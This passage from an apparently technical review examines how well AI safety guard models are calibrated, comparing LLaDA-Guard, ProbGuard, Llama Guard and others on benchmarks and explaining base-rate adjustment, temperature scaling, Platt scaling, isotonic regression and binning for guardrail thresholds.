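In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) introduce LLaDA-Guard, which doesn't predict a label directly. It hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can fill them in, once on the assumption that the text is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods is a score s, and the estimate is

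p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

If the likelihoods were exact and half of all texts were unsafe, p would be the probability that the text is unsafe. Lek and colleagues compared LLaDA-Guard with 12 other guard models on seven benchmarks that they had not used for training. One benchmark, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

| Guard model | Average ECE | Average ECE without PHTest | PHTest prompts refused |
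|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.0875 | 0.077 | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.0951 | 0.098 | 5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.1091 | 0.088 | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.1384 | 0.122 | 20% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.2577 | 0.192 | 72% |

LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE of the 13 models but the lowest ECE on only one of the seven benchmarks. Its average is low because it never ranked below sixth. A model can get a low ECE on PHTest by giving every prompt a low harm estimate, and without that benchmark, LLaDA-Guard's lead over WildGuard falls by half, from 0.022 to 0.011.

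Lek and colleagues also measured how often each model was wrong with more than 90% confidence. The rate was low for LLaDA-Guard and substantially higher for Qwen3Guard, although Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking unsafe text above safe text. This measure is closer to what a guardrail with a low threshold needs, because it counts the harmful cases with estimates below 0.1. But even a perfectly calibrated guardrail makes such errors. In the running example, where every estimate is right, groups A, B and C contain 51 harmful actions with estimates below 0.1, or 0.51% of all actions.

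While a language model is still writing a response, ProbGuard (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that the finished response will be unsafe. Huang and colleagues have the language model continue each opening 16 times and a judge model label each result, then train ProbGuard to predict the share labelled unsafe. After the first ten tokens of Qwen3-8B's responses to prompts from the PKU dataset, ProbGuard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0249, compared with 0.0979 for the strongest baseline, Qwen3Guard-stream. Another method, ShieldHead, had a slightly lower ECE than ProbGuard in one of the nine combinations of language model and dataset (0.0942 against 0.0989), although Huang and colleagues say ProbGuard was the best calibrated in all nine.

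ProbGuard had an advantage in this comparison because, unlike the existing guard models, it had trained on the quantity that the test measured. That training seems to matter more than ProbGuard's other innovation, using the probabilities of all the tokens the language model might have written next. A version that took the written tokens as input instead had an even lower ECE on the same test, 0.0179.

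The target is also too coarse for a threshold of 0.05. With 16 continuations, the smallest share above zero is 1/16, or 0.0625, and an opening with a true risk of 0.05 will produce no unsafe continuation 44% of the time. Averaging over many openings removes this noise but not the judge's errors. On the PKU data, the judge labelled 5.8% of safe responses unsafe. If it mislabels safe continuations at the same rate, the target for a completely harmless opening averages 0.058. A guardrail that predicted this average perfectly would stop every response at a threshold of 0.05.

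Huang and colleagues instead chose the cut-offs that maximized F1 on held-out data. With these cut-offs, ProbGuard reduced the average success rate of six jailbreak attacks on Qwen3-8B to 0.75%, compared with 2.42% for Llama Guard 3. The test used only harmful prompts, so it did not measure how often ProbGuard refuses harmless ones.

### What a benchmark estimate means in ordinary use

The labels in all these tests describe content, and unsafe content doesn't always lead to harm. If one unsafe answer in 50 hurts somebody, and safe answers never do, then an answer with a 0.9 probability of being unsafe has only a 0.018 probability of causing harm. Harm is even harder to judge from the text when an agent deletes files, because it depends on whether anybody still needs them.

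Benchmarks also contain a far larger share of harmful cases than ordinary traffic. In the 2024 study, that share ranged from 13% to 100%. Suppose a guard model is calibrated on a benchmark where half the cases are harmful, and it estimates a 0.9 probability that a prompt is harmful. Benchmark cases with that estimate include nine harmful ones for every harmless one. Now suppose ordinary traffic has 999 harmless cases for every harmful one, but the cases within each class are like those in the benchmark. The odds of harm at that estimate then fall from 9 to 9/999, a probability of about 0.009. At a threshold of 0.05, the guardrail should allow the prompt.

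This base-rate adjustment is the simplest way to correct a guard model's estimates. If h is the harmful share in the benchmark and h′ the share in ordinary use, the adjusted estimate p′ satisfies

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [h′/(1 − h′)] / [h/(1 − h)].

For LLaDA-Guard, adjusting from a harm rate of one half to one in 1,000 means subtracting 6.9 from the score s. The operator could instead leave the estimates unchanged and raise the cut-off from t = 0.05 to 0.981. Benchmark estimates of 0.98 and 0.99 correspond to harm probabilities of 0.047 and 0.090, so the right decision depends on a difference too small to measure with the benchmark's bins.

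The operator also has to know what share of requests is harmful in ordinary use, which Lek and colleagues note is often unknown. The assumption that each class stays the same is doubtful too, because researchers wrote many of the harmless benchmark prompts to look dangerous, and most ordinary requests don't. If harmless requests received estimates near 0.9 only a tenth as often as they do in the benchmark, the probability of harm would be 0.083 instead of 0.009, and the guardrail should refuse. Labelling 100 real requests with estimates near 0.9 would usually show which probability is closer, since about eight would be harmful at 0.083 and about one at 0.009.

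### Temperature scaling and related corrections

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence. It divides the log-odds of every estimate by a number T, so a T above 1 moves all estimates towards 0.5. With T = 2, an estimate of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and an estimate of 0.01 becomes 0.09. The operator chooses the T that makes the outcomes in a labelled sample most probable.

As Liu and colleagues point out, temperature scaling never changes which label is more probable, so decisions at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. At a low threshold, many decisions can change. With T = 2, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 would refuse every action whose original estimate was above 0.0028. If the model was overconfident only when it called something unsafe, and its low estimates were accurate, temperature scaling would make the guardrail refuse many actions it should allow.

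Liu and colleagues chose the temperature T for each model on XSTest, a benchmark of 450 prompts, and applied it to the other benchmarks. For responses, the average ECE fell for eight of the nine models, usually by about 0.02, and rose for MD-Judge from 0.114 to 0.145. For prompts, the changes were mostly small. Choosing T on even a small sample of matching data helped more. Llama Guard's ECE on the WildGuardMix prompts fell from 0.286 to 0.260 with the T from XSTest, and to 0.199 with a T chosen on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's own training data. For Llama Guard 3 on responses, the T from XSTest raised the ECE from 0.111 to 0.130, while the T from WildGuardMix lowered it to 0.086.

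The same study also tested contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples. It divides the probability of each label by the probability the model gives that label for a blank input. The average ECE for prompts fell for five of the six models but rose for WildGuard, from 0.144 to 0.241. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199. On the HarmBench prompts, which are all harmful, this reduced the ECE from 0.063 to 0.001. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where about a third of the prompts are harmful, it raised the ECE from 0.338 to 0.587. A low ECE on a benchmark with only harmful cases may therefore just mean that the model labels everything unsafe.

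A third method, batch calibration, replaces the blank input with the average estimate over a batch of real cases. In effect, it assumes that an average case should get an estimate of 0.5, which is badly wrong when harm is rare. The average estimate in the running example is 0.0111, so the method would multiply the odds of harm by 89. Group A's estimate would rise from 0.001 to 0.082, and the guardrail would refuse all 10,000 actions.

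### Platt scaling

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, to labelled outcomes by logistic regression. The new estimate is

1 / (1 + exp(−(ax + b))),

where x is the original estimate or its log-odds. If x is the log-odds, temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0, and the base-rate adjustment is the special case with a = 1.

Platt scaling fits only two parameters, which may not be enough to correct the errors. Rossellini and colleagues give an example with four equally common estimates, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, in which Platt scaling leaves a calibration error even with unlimited data, because the actual rates don't lie on any curve of the fixed S shape it uses.

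The same problem can leave a wrong decision uncorrected. Suppose group C, estimated at 0.06, has an actual harm rate of 0.03, while the other three groups are calibrated. Platt scaling, fitted to the log-odds with unlimited data, lowers C's estimate only to 0.053, because lowering it further would worsen the fit for the other groups. The guardrail still refuses C, so the regret of 120 remains.

### Isotonic regression and binning

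Isotonic regression assumes only that the harm rate doesn't fall as the estimate rises. The usual algorithm, pool-adjacent-violators, works as follows:

1. Sort the labelled actions by estimate and calculate the harm rate at each estimate.
2. Wherever a lower estimate has a higher harm rate than the next one up, merge the two and give both their combined rate.
3. Repeat until the rates no longer fall anywhere.

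With C's actual rate at 0.03 and B's at 0.04, the two groups are in the wrong order. The algorithm merges them and gives both a rate of 33/900, or 0.037. The guardrail then correctly allows both.

Gopalan and colleagues proved that, with enough data, this algorithm does nearly as well as the increasing correction that is best for all users, so the operator can recalibrate without knowing the threshold. Their proof uses the fact that moving an estimate closer to the actual harm rate never raises any user's expected loss. The guarantee doesn't cover grouping loss, which no correction of the estimates alone can remove.

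Rossellini and colleagues proved a bound for a finite sample. After isotonic regression on n outcomes, the cutoff calibration error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

(30 + 2√(2 ln(2/δ))) / √n.

They also propose a modified form of Platt scaling with the same guarantee. The bound holds whatever the data look like, but it is very loose for rare harms. With 10,000 outcomes and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.35. A guardrail that estimated zero for every action in the running example would have an error of only 0.0111, and getting the bound below that takes about 10 million outcomes. The actual error after isotonic regression is probably much smaller, but the operator would have to check this on separate data.

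Isotonic regression can also produce estimates of exactly 0 or 1. If the 2,000 actions with the lowest estimates include no harmful ones, their new estimate is 0. But 2,000 harmless outcomes only rule out a harm rate above about 0.0015, so the data don't justify allowing these actions at a threshold of 0.001. An operator could use 0.0015 as the estimate instead.

An estimate of 1 is a problem when the sample comes from a benchmark, because adjusting for the base rate can't change it. Suppose half the cases in a benchmark are harmful, including all of the 100 cases with the highest estimates. The true harmful share at those estimates could still be 97%. If one case in 1,000 is harmful in ordinary use, a 97% share in the benchmark corresponds to a harm probability of about 0.03, which is below a threshold of 0.05. But the recalibrated guardrail would still give an estimate of 1 and refuse the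 action.

Uniform-mass binning sorts the actions by estimate, divides them into bins with equal numbers of actions, and replaces every estimate in a bin with the bin's harm rate. Gopalan and colleagues prove similar guarantees for this method. However, large bins work badly when harm is rare, because most of them contain only safe actions. With ten bins, the top bin in the running example contains the 1,000 actions in groups B, C and D and has a harm rate of 0.102. The guardrail then refuses B as well, and the total loss rises from 949 to 1,069, although the original estimates were perfectly calibrated. More bins would avoid this, but each would contain fewer harmful actions, so its harm rate would be less certain.

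### Effects on decisions

Few studies of guard models measure how recalibration affects missed harms and needless refusals. Liu and colleagues counted both errors only before recalibration. At their cut-off of 0.5, temperature scaling leaves both counts unchanged. Contextual calibration can change them, and for Llama Guard it has the same effect as lowering the cut-off for prompts from 0.5 to about 0.25. A lower cut-off can only reduce missed harms and increase needless refusals, but the study doesn't report by how much. Isotonic regression did improve decisions in the hate-speech experiments by Perez-Lebel and colleagues described earlier.

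In *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how many decisions recalibration changes, using images instead of text. They generated pictures of 64 concepts, some unsafe or copyrighted, with three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. A separate model scored how closely each picture matched its concept, and they treated this score as a probability. They used 2,688 human-labeled pictures to fit an isotonic and a Platt correction for each of two ways of requesting a concept, then tested the corrections on six sets of 192 other pictures.

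The original ECE was between 0.091 and 0.176. Isotonic regression reduced it to between 0.039 and 0.081, and Platt scaling to between 0.057 and 0.107. Xu and colleagues applied 19 policy thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.95, to the scores before and after correction. Isotonic regression changed 5% to 10% of decisions when averaged over the thresholds, depending on the test set. The largest change at any one threshold ranged from 9.7% to 16.9%, and always occurred between 0.45 and 0.60. Platt scaling changed fewer decisions, at most 12.6%.

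Xu and colleagues did not count how many of the changed decisions were right. Isotonic regression lowered the Brier scores, which weight all thresholds equally, by 0.019 to 0.033. The changes therefore improved decisions on average across thresholds, judged by the human labels, but could still have made them worse at a particular threshold such as 0.05. The pictures used for fitting came from the same mixture of ordinary, altered and disguised requests as the test pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how well the corrections would work on a kind of request missing from the sample.
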